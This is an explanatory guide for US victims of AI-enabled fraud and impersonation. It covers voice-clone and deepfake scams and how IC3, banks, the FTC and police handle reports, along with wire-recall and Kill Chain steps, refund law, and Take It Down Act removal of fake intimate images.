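# Reporting AI-enabled fraud and impersonation: where victims can go, and who combines the reports

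## What counts as AI-enabled harm, and what can a report achieve?

In AI-enabled fraud and impersonation, someone uses artificial intelligence to deceive a person or to pass as somebody else. The offender may copy a relative's voice, fake a video of a celebrity, have a chatbot write the messages in a romance scam, or make a fake sexual image of a real person. A victim in the United States can report the case to a bank, the police, the platform where it happened, and public databases of harm involving AI. Victims can also report to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which takes reports of internet crime online, and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. Each does something different with the report, and few record whether AI played a part.

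In this report, a scam is a deception that leads a person to hand over money or information. US agencies have no common definition of a scam, which makes it difficult to add their figures together. AI-enabled harm is harm to a person in which someone used AI as a tool, so it excludes harm from a chatbot that gives bad medical advice on its own. A voice clone is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person. A deepfake is a realistic image, video or audio recording of a person that someone made or altered with AI. *Deepfake Media Scams*, an FBI leaflet for the public, defines deepfakes in much the same way. Under either definition, a voice clone is a kind of deepfake.

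The definition of AI-enabled harm is broad enough to cover both a scammer who has a chatbot correct his spelling and one who uses AI to imitate a kidnapped child. Any single count of "AI scams" therefore combines the two kinds of case.

### Four cases, and who knows what

On 14 May 2026, a man phoned Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, and said he had her daughter, who was in fact at work all day. Del Mastro heard what sounded like her daughter crying and apologising, and heard the voice again about four hours later. She and her husband sent $5,400 in four payments, to be collected as cash in Mexico. Del Mastro gave this account in *The Worst Day of My Life* (2026), her written testimony for *The AI Deception Machine* (2026), a July hearing of the Senate Special Committee on Aging about fraud against older people.

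Del Mastro could observe the voice, the threats, two phone numbers and the receipts, but not what produced the voice. Her testimony never mentions AI. Leib (2026) was right to use the word "suspected" in *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice*, because fake-kidnapping calls are older than voice cloning. According to AMBER Advocate, earlier callers posed as the relative themselves or played generic recordings of someone screaming. A mother's certainty that she heard her own daughter makes a clone more likely but doesn't prove it. The caller knows what produced the voice, and if he used a commercial voice service, that company may have his account details and the audio he supplied. The money-transfer firms should have a record of who collected the cash.

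A deepfake video of a celebrity promoting an investment leaves more evidence, because the victim can often save it. *Scamplified* (Winters, 2025), a Consumer Federation of America report, describes a Texas woman who put over $10,000 into a scheme after watching what looked and sounded like Elon Musk. An 86-year-old in Ontario lost more than $900,000 on a fake cryptocurrency platform promoted with a deepfake of Canada's prime minister (Foran, *Ontario senior bilked out of $900K after falling victim to crypto scam*, 2026).

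Each of these women saw one pitch and her own payments, but a payment company can see payments from many customers. In November 2026 a fake Musk livestream promised to double any cryptocurrency that viewers sent, and within about two hours hundreds of customers of the exchange Coinbase tried to pay. Coinbase blocked about $4.7 million of these payments, according to *Deepfake Elon Musk nearly costs viewers $4.7 million in crypto* (Arntz, 2026). CyberSec24's *Fake Elon Musk Livestream Pushes $4.7 Million Crypto Scam* (2026) puts that at about 91% of the attempted transfers. It lists warning signs including the promise to multiply money, the pressure of a live event and payments to newly created wallets, all of which a company could spot without knowing that the video was fake.

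The victim of a romance scam has the whole correspondence on her phone but may not know that a machine wrote it. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations and five victims, and found that the operations already used language models widely. They also ran a week-long experiment in which 22 people chatted with two partners, both presented as human, though one was a language model. Participants trusted the model more, and compliance with its requests was 46%, against 18% for the human operators. The sample is small, but the result gives little reason to expect victims to notice when they are talking to a model.

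An AI company may be no better at recognizing a scam, even when its own logs contain the text. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-scam dialogues through three popular content filters, which flagged none of them, probably because friendly, attentive conversation looks harmless until somebody asks for money. The victim's bank sees the payment but not the conversation that led to it.

The victim of a fake intimate image knows the picture is false because she never posed for it. She usually doesn't know who made it, what tool they used, or how many copies exist, though the platform can tell which account uploaded it. Legis1 reported that in May 2026 federal prosecutors used the Take It Down Act, a US law against publishing intimate images without consent, to charge two men with publishing AI-generated sexual images. Such cases may involve no payment, and then banks have nothing to report.

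### Five things a report can do

A report can help recover money, remove content, start an investigation, warn other people, or add to a count of incidents. Each purpose requires different information, and some require it sooner than others.

Recovering stolen money depends on how quickly the victim reports the fraud and on having the account numbers. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes home buyers who wired over $449,000 to an impostor in August 2025. They told their bank, and their attorneys contacted the receiving bank without success. After the buyers filed with IC3, its staff asked the receiving bank for a freeze through the Financial Fraud Kill Chain, the FBI process for stopping stolen money before the thief moves it on, and the full sum was still there. The freeze did not depend on knowing how the impostor had written the email. Victims who seek help recovering their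 money also risk a recovery scam, a second fraud in which someone offers to get the lost money back.

A platform needs the address of the post to remove a fake image or an impostor's account. An investigation needs evidence and an agency willing to open a case, which IC3 does not do itself. The FBI's *Frequently Asked Questions* for complainants explains that IC3 analysts review complaints and forward them "as appropriate" to other agencies, which decide whether to investigate, and that complainants should not expect news from IC3. One complaint seldom prompts a police investigation, but many combined can. Complaints to IC3 tied more than $48.7 million in losses to a single call-centre network in Noida, India, and the FBI says this encouraged Indian investigators to pursue the network.

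Warnings can reach particular people as well as the public. In Operation Level Up, the FBI used complaint data to find victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud. Agents notified 3,780 of them in 2025, and 78% had not known they were being scammed. Warnings are most useful against emerging misuse, meaning harmful uses of AI that are new or have just become cheap or good enough to spread. Before anyone can warn about such a use, somebody has to notice that the reports describe a new method.

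Counting is even slower, and a count of reports leaves out victims who don't report. A victimisation survey can reach some of them, because researchers ask a representative sample of people what happened to them, whether or not they reported it.

No single channel does all five. The U.S. Postal Inspection Service's *The Scam May Be AI, But The Loss Is Real* directs victims to the bank or payment provider, the Inspection Service, the FTC, IC3, the platform and, after a large loss or a threat, the local police. IC3 perhaps comes closest to a general service. The FBI lists IC3's roles as collection, analysis, referral, coordination and public awareness, and adds that IC3 can alert banks if a complaint meets certain criteria, but it does not list removing fake images from websites.

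Whether a scammer used AI matters a great deal for issuing warnings and counting cases, but hardly at all for getting money back. A person who has just lost her savings therefore has little immediate reason to mention AI in her report, and a bank trying to stop a wire transfer has little reason to ask about it.

### From a phone call to a published figure

This invented case is simpler than Del Mastro's. A mother in the United States hears what sounds like her adult son on the phone, crying and saying that he has caused a car crash and is in jail. A man who says he is the son's lawyer then asks for $9,000 in bail. She wires it from her bank account to an account at another US bank. Two hours later, her son calls from work. The caller used a voice clone, as she suspects, but she has no recording. She has the number that called her, the wire receipt, and the recipient's name and account number.

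If she files a complaint with IC3 that afternoon, she will have both suspected a clone and decided to report it. Most knowledge of AI's involvement is probably lost before this point, when victims do not suspect AI or do not report. The FBI acknowledges that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved.

The FBI's IC3 complaint form asks the victim for her contact details, the transaction, whatever she knows about the offender, an account of what happened, and any email headers. It doesn't ask about AI, so the complaint will mention the voice or AI only if she includes them in her account. Even if she had recorded the call, she couldn't submit the recording, because IC3 accepts no attachments. She also can't amend the complaint, so if she learns something later, she has to file a new one. She should keep a copy of the original, which the Office for Victims of Crime's *Report Fraud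 to the FBI* (2026) warns she can print or save only before she closes the form.

An analyst may then classify the complaint. According to the FBI, analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and assign each one an adjusted loss and a single crime type, so near-identical uses of a cloned voice can be counted in different categories. Her complaint about the bail call most likely goes under Confidence/Romance, which includes the "grandparent" scam and other schemes that play on family feeling. It might have gone under Extortion if the caller had threatened to hurt the son, or under Government Impersonation if the caller had posed as a police officer.

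The analyst can add the AI descriptor only after choosing a crime type. The descriptor is for a complaint whose information "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", so it depends on the complaint's wording. If Del Mastro had pasted those two pages of her testimony into the form, with the voice in capital letters and no mention of AI, her complaint would have fallen outside the definition. A complaint from a victim who wrongly blamed AI for the work of a good mimic would have met it. The analyst has no audio to check either account.

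The FBI keeps the complaint and, under its privacy terms, may share it with police, regulators and private-sector partners. If the parent also reports to the FTC, her report enters Consumer Sentinel, the FTC's database of consumer reports, which law enforcement agencies can search. The FTC describes these reports as unverified, and they come from nearly 180 sources, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. When one organisation passes reports to another, a label such as the AI descriptor is kept only if the receiving database has a field for it. The parent's own words may be kept even if the label is lost, but the FTC deletes reports more than five years old, so nobody will be able to reread those for signs of AI that everyone missed at the time.

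The last step is publication. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the FBI gave its first annual figures for AI-related complaints, with 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses. The parent's $9,000 belongs in the Confidence/Romance total whatever she wrote, but it belongs in the AI total only if her complaint was labeled as AI-related. The FBI's tables sort AI-related complaints by crime type, not by what the AI did, so readers cannot separate cloned voices from fake videos or machine-written messages.

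### Complaint, crime record, suspicious activity report, AI incident

The parent's call could give rise to four different records, which people discussing "reports" of AI fraud easily confuse.

| Record | Who creates it | Who can read it | Must it involve AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The victim, or someone acting for her, on her own account of events | The agency and the partners with which it shares complaints | No |
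| Crime record | Police, when they log the matter as a crime | Police and prosecutors; the public sees totals | No |
| Suspicious activity report | A bank, which must file with the US Treasury when it suspects crime | The Treasury and law enforcement; the bank may not tell the customer | No |
| AI incident | Editors or software, usually working from news coverage | Anyone | Yes |

One call may produce all four records or only one, and no common case number links them. Del Mastro spoke to journalists, and her case is now in at least two AI incident databases, which are public collections of cases in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. If a parent never speaks to a journalist, the call will probably never be recorded as an AI incident, even if AI was certainly used.

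The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1505* is based on a single news story. Its editors date the incident to 24 May, ten days after the call. Because the tool is unknown, they identify the developers only as makers of deepfake and synthetic audio technology. They write that the scammers "reportedly" used AI. The other entry, the OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Used in Fake Kidnapping Scam Leads to Financial Loss* (2026), comes from a news monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body. Software wrote the entry's summary and its explanation of why the case qualifies. The explanation presents the use of AI as established and calls the case a clear one. Neither entry cites a recording or a forensic test, so the evidence doesn't support the OECD entry's certainty.

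## Where should a US victim who lost money report, and in what order?

A victim who has just sent money to a scammer should first contact her bank or payment company, then file a complaint with IC3, then call the local police. A report to the FTC can wait until that evening, and complaints to the state attorney general or the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, can wait for days. Only the first two steps offer much chance of stopping the money, and that chance shrinks as the thief moves the money. Anyone who thinks that she or a relative is in physical danger should call 911 before any of this.

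### The bank or payment company

The victim should call her bank on the number printed on her card or statement and ask for a recall, in which her bank asks the receiving bank to send the money back. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* advises her to ask for a hold-harmless letter as well. In this letter, her bank typically promises to cover the receiving bank's losses if returning the money was a mistake. Without that promise, the receiving bank may hesitate to take money from its own customer's account.

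The victim's bank needs the date, the amount and the recipient's account details. It cannot force another bank to return the money, and recalling the payment recovers little once the recipient's account is empty. The FBI warns that banks also differ in how much they will do.

A victim who paid in some other way makes the same call to the company that handled the payment, such as a payment app, card issuer or cryptocurrency exchange. A money-transfer firm can usually stop a cash payment only until somebody collects it, which would have left Del Mastro very little time. The U.S. Postal Inspection Service advises victims who paid in cryptocurrency to contact law enforcement immediately, because tracing is difficult but an early report may leave some chance of recovery.

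The victim should tell the bank exactly how the payment happened, especially whether she sent it herself, because her legal right to a refund can depend on that.

### When does the bank owe a refund?

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rule, Regulation E, protect consumers against unauthorized transfers from their accounts. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021) define an unauthorized transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority and that gives the consumer no benefit.

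Suppose a scammer phones a customer, poses as her bank, persuades her to read out a confirmation code, and uses it to send himself money through a payment app. This is an unauthorized transfer, even though she gave him the code. According to the CFPB, the bank cannot hold her carelessness against her, and her account agreement cannot waive her rights. Once she reports the error, by phone or in writing, the bank must start investigating promptly, and it must correct an error within one business day of finding it. She has 60 days to report from when the bank sends the statement showing the transfer, and she may bear part of the loss if she reports late.

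If the scammer persuades her to press "send" herself, the transfer falls outside the definition because she initiated it. A victim who heard the same cloned voice and lost the same sum would have a right to a refund only if the scammer had moved the money himself. British banks, by contrast, must refund many payments that customers were deceived into making.

Bank wires have even less protection. Courts have traditionally applied Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a commercial law that the states have adopted. Mayer Brown's *Second Circuit Poised to Rule on What Law Applies* (2025) explains that liability under Article 4A depends on whether the bank had commercially reasonable security procedures and followed them in good faith. A bank that confirmed its customer's identity and then carried out her instruction has probably met that standard, even if a scammer persuaded her to send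 the money.

New York's attorney general is suing Citibank to bring some online wire transfers under the stronger federal law. The case was still before a federal appeals court in May, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies* (2026). At an April hearing, the judges seemed receptive to Citibank's argument that the law exempts wires, according to *Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'* (Perera, 2026). A win for New York would mainly help people whose accounts were entered by a thief. A customer who ordered the wire herself would still have to explain why it was unauthorized.

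Suing the bank for missing the warning signs is difficult too. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed a Texas man's claim that Citibank had ignored red flags while romance scammers took nearly $4 million from his family trusts, according to Law360's *Citibank Defeats Texas Man's $20M NFT Romance Scam Suit*. A bank may still choose to refund a customer, so asking for a refund is worthwhile.

### Filing with IC3

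In the payments step of the FBI's seven-step complaint form, the victim states whether she has contacted her bank. For a wire, she should give the names, numbers and banks of the sending and receiving accounts. For a cryptocurrency payment, the useful details are the wallet addresses and the transaction hash, the long code that identifies a transfer. She should leave Social Security numbers and dates of birth off the form.

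Official advice conflicts on where in the complaint to put the payment details. The Office for Victims of Crime says a victim may skip the fields for individual transactions and type the details into the description instead. In its guidance on freezing money, the FBI says it is vital that the complaint contain the banking information "in provided fields". A victim who hopes for a freeze should therefore fill in the fields.

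The form has no question about AI, so victims can mention it only in the description, which allows 3,500 characters. The Office for Victims of Crime says that a long narrative is unhelpful and that payment details and the scammer's contact information matter most. That advice is sensible for recovering money, but it also encourages victims to leave out the detail that the AI descriptor depends on. One sentence is enough, such as "I believe the caller used AI to copy my son's voice."

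The form works only on a laptop or desktop, and the victim must finish it in one sitting, so she should draft her answers in a separate document. She can mark any later complaint as an update to the first. People aged 60 or over can get help with the form from the National Elder Fraud Hotline, 833-372-8311, which is open on weekdays.

### The Financial Fraud Kill Chain, step by step

A complaint to IC3 can lead to an attempt to freeze the money. For a payment between two US banks, the process runs as follows.

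1. The victim asks her bank for a recall and files a complaint with full banking details.
2. IC3's Recovery Asset Team, which the FBI set up in 2018 to work with banks on freezes, checks whether the case meets its criteria.
3. If it does, the team sends the transaction details to its contact at the receiving bank and asks the bank to freeze the account.
4. If the money has already moved and the team knows where it went, the team asks the next bank for a freeze as well. The FBI calls this a "second hop".
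5. The receiving bank replies, and the team contacts the relevant FBI field office.

The FBI handles money sent abroad through its *International Kill Chain Process*. An automated system forwards viable complaints to the team, which sends those that are complete and meet its thresholds to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) and to FBI offices at home and abroad. FinCEN then contacts its counterpart in the destination country, which decides what it can do under local law. A freeze is most likely if law enforcement learns of the wire within 72 hours, according to FinCEN (2026). Victims cannot apply to FinCEN directly, so they or their bank must go through IC3 or a field office of the Secret Service, which investigates financial crime.

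The FBI reports that the Kill Chain handled 3,900 incidents in 2025 and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, which it calls a 58% success rate. Because that rate is a share of dollars, a few large freezes can raise it, and a victim can't use it to estimate the chance that any of her own money will be frozen.

Very few cases enter the process. IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints that year, about 259 for every Kill Chain incident. Many of those complaints involved no stolen money, or none that had passed through a bank. But even among the 452,868 complaints that the FBI counts as cyber-enabled fraud, there was less than one Kill Chain incident for every hundred. The frozen money equaled about 3% of all losses reported to IC3.

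Kill Chain cases tend to be large, involving about $298,000 on average, compared with an average loss of $20,699 across all complaints. The FBI doesn't give the current thresholds in its public descriptions of the process. In 2019 the international process required a wire of at least $50,000, according to *Hit by Wire Transfer Fraud?* (2019), guidance from ALTA, a trade association for the title insurance industry. The FBI now tells victims to file whatever the amount, which is good advice, but the team may not act on a small loss.

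A freeze also doesn't guarantee that the victim gets the money back. In the 2025 fiscal year, victims and banks reported $362.6 million to FinCEN's international programme. Foreign partners froze $182.2 million of it, and $95.5 million went back to victims that year, according to FinCEN. Victims therefore got back about 26 cents for each dollar reported. The programme received only 392 referrals.

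A complaint can also protect the next victim. In March 2025 a Missouri home buyer's complaint about a $1.3 million wire led the receiving bank to freeze the account. The following month a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank questioned the payment and alerted the city's bank, which recalled the wire.

### Local police

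Advice differs on when to involve the police. The U.S. Postal Inspection Service suggests calling them after a significant loss or a threat, while AARP, an organisation for older Americans, tells victims to report to both the police and IC3 immediately. If a bank transfer is still in progress, the IC3 complaint should come first because it can start the Kill Chain. The police should come first if someone is in danger or a courier is coming to collect cash.

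Police can log a crime, give the victim a report number and look for suspects within reach. They can do much less about a caller overseas and cannot order the victim's bank to refund her. Report forms vary by place. One online form for police reports, the *Fraud Packet Intake Form*, asks for the payment history, a log of contacts with the bank and a signed affidavit. It tells victims to leave out full account numbers and give the supporting financial documents to the detective later. A victim who has filled in the IC3 form might well assume that the police already have her account numbers. If she suspects a voice clone, she can tell the officer and should ask for the written report to include that suspicion.

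### The FTC and the remaining channels

Reports to the other bodies are worth making, but they seldom bring money back quickly.

| Where to report | When it is most useful | What it can do | What it will not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | After any scam | Add the report to Consumer Sentinel, where investigators can search it | Resolve her individual case |
| Platform | When the scam began or continued on a social network, dating site or messaging app | Remove the account or advertisement | Recover a bank payment |
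| Postal Inspection Service | When the scammer or the victim used the US Mail | Investigate mail fraud | Reverse a wire |
| State attorney general | When a company's conduct may have harmed many people | Investigate and sue companies | Act as her private lawyer |
| CFPB | When a bank or payment company mishandles her claim | Send her complaint to the company for a response | Rule on the dispute as a court would |

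The FTC, the CFPB and attorneys general generally accept a written account, so the victim can mention suspected AI there. Platforms often offer a menu of reasons, and "impersonation" may be the closest choice. The victim should save the profile and messages before reporting them, because she may lose access if the platform removes the account.

A complaint to the CFPB is strongest when it identifies a rule that the bank broke. For example, a bank cannot delay investigating an unauthorized transfer while it waits for the customer to send more information. A victim who sent the money herself has fewer such rules to cite.

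An attorney general can sue the operator of an entire payment system. In July 2026 a New York judge allowed the state's suit against the operator of Zelle, a payment service, to go ahead (Pape, 2026, *Early Warning loses bid to toss NY Zelle fraud suit*). The state accuses the company of enabling more than $1 billion in scams. Such a case could change how the company treats future customers, but it comes far too late to stop any one payment.

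Fraud.org, a consumer site, also takes complaints and shares them with agencies, according to its page *Generative AI is fueling sophisticated impersonation scams*. Reporting there does not replace a direct complaint to IC3 while money is still being transferred.

### How victims fare

For *Scams in the US are at a record high* (Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz, 2026), the Associated Press and the documentary programme FRONTLINE interviewed 58 people in the United States who had lost money to online scams. Their losses ranged from several thousand dollars to $4 million. Only one got any money back, through a settlement with her bank.

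One of them, a widower whom the reporters call Simon, lost $800,000 to a woman he met online who turned out not to exist. He said that the local police immediately told him to "kiss that money goodbye", and that nothing came of his report to the FBI. The reporters later used leaked documents and cryptocurrency wallet addresses to trace his money to a scam compound in Myanmar, but this did not get his savings back.

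Some victims were left with debts and tax bills. Simon still had to repay $185,000 he had borrowed, and he owed tax on money he had withdrawn for the scammer. Susan Bivins, a retired nurse, emptied her retirement accounts for a man posing as a federal agent and then received an $80,000 tax bill. Since 2018, US tax law has barred victims of many common scams from deducting their losses, though a bill in Congress would restore the deduction. Anyone who withdrew retirement savings to pay a scammer should therefore get tax advice early.

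Banks weren't always sympathetic either. Debra Fox, who lost $58,000 in a romance scam, said a bank representative told her she would be responsible for any fraud linked to her accounts. Other victims said banks had abruptly frozen or closed their accounts. Several of the 58 had contemplated suicide, and two had attempted it.

One recovery among these 58 people does not give a national recovery rate, because they are not a random sample. Their experience is compatible with the Kill Chain's 58%, which covers only money in cases the FBI took up. Someone who sends money to a supposed partner for months may discover the fraud long after the first payments have been moved elsewhere.

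### Recovery scams and the fake IC3

After his loss, Simon heard from another scammer, who offered to connect him with the Secret Service for a fee. Recovery scams like this one work on people who have already shown they can pay and who badly want to believe the offer. The FBI counted 10,516 complaints about recovery scams involving cryptocurrency in 2025, with $1.4 billion in losses. That sum may include losses from the original scams, so it may overstate what the recovery scams took.

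In July 2026 the FBI warned that scammers were impersonating IC3. In one version, a victim tells the scammer that she will report him to the FBI. Somebody posing as an agent then contacts her on Facebook Messenger with a link to "update" her complaint. The link may carry malicious code or collect more of her financial details. It is safer to stop replying and report the scam without telling the scammer.

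In another version, deepfake videos on social media show a senior FBI leader urging victims to file complaints on a fake IC3 website. The site looks much like the real one, but every link except the complaint form leads back to the home page. The one-step form asks only for a name, phone number, email address, type of scam and estimated loss. The victim then gets a reference number and a promise that someone will be in touch. From these details, a scammer knows whom to call, what story to tell and roughly how much the victim lost.

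A victim should type ic3.gov into the browser's address bar to reach the real site. The FBI advises against using a search engine, and anyone who uses one anyway should skip the sponsored results. Checking the address is more reliable than studying a video for odd hands or shadows, since the FBI acknowledges that AI-generated content is often difficult to identify.

IC3 has no social media accounts and never contacts people by phone, email or chat. But a genuine FBI agent from a local field office may call about a complaint. The victim can hang up, look up the field office's number herself and call back. IC3 never charges to recover money or refers victims to a company that does.

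### The $9,000 case, hour by hour

Suppose the mother in the invented bail case wires the $9,000 at 1 p.m. on a weekday, and her son calls from work at 3 p.m.

At 3:05 she calls her bank, says she wired money to a scammer, and asks for a recall and a hold-harmless letter. She also asks the bank to contact the receiving bank's fraud department directly. She writes down the employee's name, the time and the case number. If the "lawyer" calls again, she doesn't answer.

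By 3:30 she is drafting her IC3 complaint. She copies the recipient's name, account number and bank from the wire receipt into the transaction fields, and puts the caller's phone number in the section about the suspect. Her short description says she suspects the caller used an AI copy of her son's voice. She files before 4 p.m., saves the confirmation page and gives the bank her submission number.

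Then she gathers her evidence, while she still remembers the call clearly:

- the call log, with the number, time and length of each call, and later the phone bill
- any voicemail, recording, message or image, as the original file
- the wire receipt, including the bank's reference number
- a note of every conversation with the bank
- her own account of the call, including what the voice said and whether it answered her questions

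That last detail could help an investigator, because a generic recording of someone crying cannot answer questions, though a human mimic could. She has no recording of this call, but a victim who has a file should keep the original as well as any screenshot or copy. FinCEN encourages banks to pass on the names and hash values of files that scammers sent. A hash value is a short code calculated from a file's exact contents, so a screenshot or a re-recorded clip would have a different one.

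At about 5 p.m. she calls the police non-emergency number and asks for a report number. That evening she reports the fraud to the FTC. If she gave the caller any passwords, she changes them, and if she gave him sensitive financial information, she freezes her credit, which makes it harder for him to borrow in her name.

The next morning she calls her bank again and asks whether the receiving bank has replied. If the money has moved to another account and her bank knows which one, she files an update with IC3, because the Recovery Asset Team can pursue money that has moved a second time. If the money has gone abroad, the 72-hour period has already started.

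She may not recover her money, even though she took every step quickly. She ordered the wire herself, so she probably has no legal right to a refund. Her loss is also much smaller than the average Kill Chain incident, so the team may not take it up. But she reported within hours and can name the receiving account, which improves her chances. If the thief has not emptied that account, her bank's recall may work without the FBI's help.

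Over the following week, she can ask the bank for a written decision, and complain to the CFPB if the bank ignores her or mishandles the claim. If a stranger calls and says he has found her $9,000 but needs a fee to release it, she should hang up and file a new complaint about him.

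## Where can victims report fake intimate images and impersonation that took no money?

If a victim has lost no money, her bank can do little, and the urgent task is usually to get an image or account taken down. She should start with the platform that hosts it, because only the platform can remove it. For a fake intimate image, she can then use an image-matching service to block copies elsewhere, and complain to the FTC if the platform does nothing within 48 hours. The FTC also advises victims to report the perpetrator to the local police and the FBI. If the image shows a child, the family should also report it to the CyberTipline, which is run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit.

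### Asking a platform to remove an image

Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images published without the consent of the person shown. It covers public websites and apps that mainly host their users' posts, and sites that regularly publish such images. The Act exempts email, broadband providers and sites that mostly publish material they select themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a legal briefing for Congress.

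The person in the image can file the request or authorise someone else to do it. A valid request is in writing and contains:

- enough information for the platform to find the image, such as the address of the post
- a short statement that she believes in good faith that she did not consent to its publication, with any details that help the platform check this
- her signature and contact details, or those of her representative

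She doesn't have to show how somebody made the image. A platform can therefore meet its legal duty without recording whether AI was involved.

The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows of. The FTC enforces these duties and can seek penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to its *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026). If the platform misses the deadline, the victim can report it on the FTC's complaint site for the Act. The FTC asks for the platform's name, where the image is and what happened when she requested its removal. One report can cover up to five images on the same platform, and she doesn't need to list duplicates.

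The Act leaves some doubt about whether its removal duty covers deepfakes. Its criminal provisions distinguish "intimate visual depictions" from "digital forgeries", but its removal provisions mention only depictions. A court might infer that Congress meant to leave forgeries out. But as the Congressional Research Service also points out, the Act defines a digital forgery as an intimate visual depiction that someone made or altered with technology, which suggests that a forgery is one kind of depiction. This reading fits the definition better, and the FTC applies the duty to both real and fake images, so victims have no reason to wait for a court to settle the question before requesting removal.

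### What has happened since May 2026

Most large platforms had a way to report fake intimate images by the legal deadline. For Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, reporters checked 16 apps and platforms three times in the week before the deadline and found one on all but Apple's App Store. Some were hard to find. Snap's app, for example, had no option that mentioned deepfakes. Bluesky appeared to accept reports only from people with an account.

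It is much harder to tell whether platforms remove the images within the 48-hour limit, because the Act doesn't require them to publish any figures. In Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, asked them to publish figures voluntarily, including the number of requests, the share they granted and the average time to removal. Advocates for victims also complained that platforms don't explain how they decide which posts to remove, according to Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026).

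Before the deadline, X removed AI-generated nude images far more quickly after copyright complaints than after complaints under its own nudity policy, Hindi reported in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (2026). This gives some reason to expect that a legal demand helps. Copyright is awkward for most victims to use because the photographer usually owns the picture. The new Act lets the person in the image make a legal demand herself, but X may not respond as quickly as it did to copyright complaints.

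Pfefferkorn also worries that platforms will remove lawful material. The Act protects platforms that do so in good faith, sets no penalty for dishonest requests and requires no appeal process, so platforms are safest deleting whatever somebody reports. If platforms do publish their figures, a high removal rate could reflect wrongful removals as well as good service to victims.

The FTC has sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. The FTC said these companies appeared to have no process for removal requests. The agency does not appear to have published how many complaints it has received about platforms.

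The Justice Department has also seized websites that published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). In September a court sentenced James Strahler to 15 years in prison. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) describes this as the first sentence under the Act. The Act allows at most two years in prison for publishing a single image of an adult and three for one of a minor. Strahler had many victims and had also threatened violence, so his sentence is a poor guide to what a typical offender would receive.

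Some sites ignore removal requests. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) describes one that, as far as the researchers could tell, has no formal removal process and honours neither copyright claims nor requests under the Act. A victim can still ask Google to remove the page from its search results, using the option for content that falsely shows her in a sexual act. The image stays online, but people who search for her name are less likely to find it.

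### Image-matching services

A removal request reaches only one platform, but StopNCII, a free service for adults run by the Revenge Porn Helpline, can reach several at once. It accepts deepfakes as well as real images. The victim opens a case and selects the image on her phone or computer. The service then computes a digital fingerprint, or hash, of the image on her device and sends only that fingerprint to participating platforms, which look for matches. A platform that finds a match can remove the image if it breaks the platform's content rules, according to Engadget's *Microsoft joins coalition to scrub revenge and deepfake porn from Bing*.

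NCMEC runs a similar service, Take It Down, for images of people under 18. The Act and the FTC's complaint site have the same name, so families may confuse them. Users can stay anonymous, and the image never leaves their device. In 2025 the service received more than 130,000 submissions about more than 273,000 images and videos, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Those figures count requests for help and don't show how many images platforms removed.

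How well matching works depends on the type of fingerprint. An exact hash matches only an unaltered file. A perceptual hash is based on how the picture looks, so it can still match after someone resizes or compresses the file, but a heavy crop or large edit may prevent a match.

Neither type can recognise a new fake. If someone generates ten different nudes from one holiday photo, each has its own fingerprint. The Act's duty to remove duplicates covers only identical copies, so the victim must find and report each new version. Pfefferkorn expects victims to struggle to keep up, because AI can produce distinct images so quickly.

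The victim also needs a copy of the image to make a fingerprint. A student who hears that classmates are sharing a fake nude of her in a private chat may never see the file, especially if the messages disappear. Even if she has the file, the fingerprint helps only on platforms that take part. NCMEC's service works on public or unencrypted sites and apps, according to the State of Indiana's *Take It Down Initiative*, so it cannot find copies in encrypted chats.

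### The CyberTipline and its 1.5 million AI reports

The CyberTipline takes reports of suspected child sexual exploitation from the public and from companies, and NCMEC makes them available to the police. The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025. Companies sent over 99% of them, and five companies sent more than three quarters. Only about 5,700 came directly from a victim.

NCMEC linked 1.5 million of the 2025 reports to generative AI, up from 67,000 in 2024. This increase does not represent a twentyfold rise in AI-generated abuse images, according to the breakdown in NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026).

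| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Suspected abuse material that Amazon found in AI training data | More than 1.1 million |
| Other finds of abuse material in AI training data | More than 12,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-generated abuse material | More than 7,000 |
| Users who tried to generate it from an uploaded image and a text prompt | More than 30,000 |
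| Users who used AI tools to alter abuse material, without a text prompt | More than 145,000 |
| Other uses of AI, such as exploitation through chat | More than 3,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to say what it was | More than 133,000 |

Amazon accounted for roughly 73% of the total. Only about 0.5% of the reports clearly concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-made material. Including attempts to generate it and alterations of existing material raises the figure to about 182,000, or 12%. That is still a serious number, and some of the 133,000 reports that NCMEC could not classify may belong in it.

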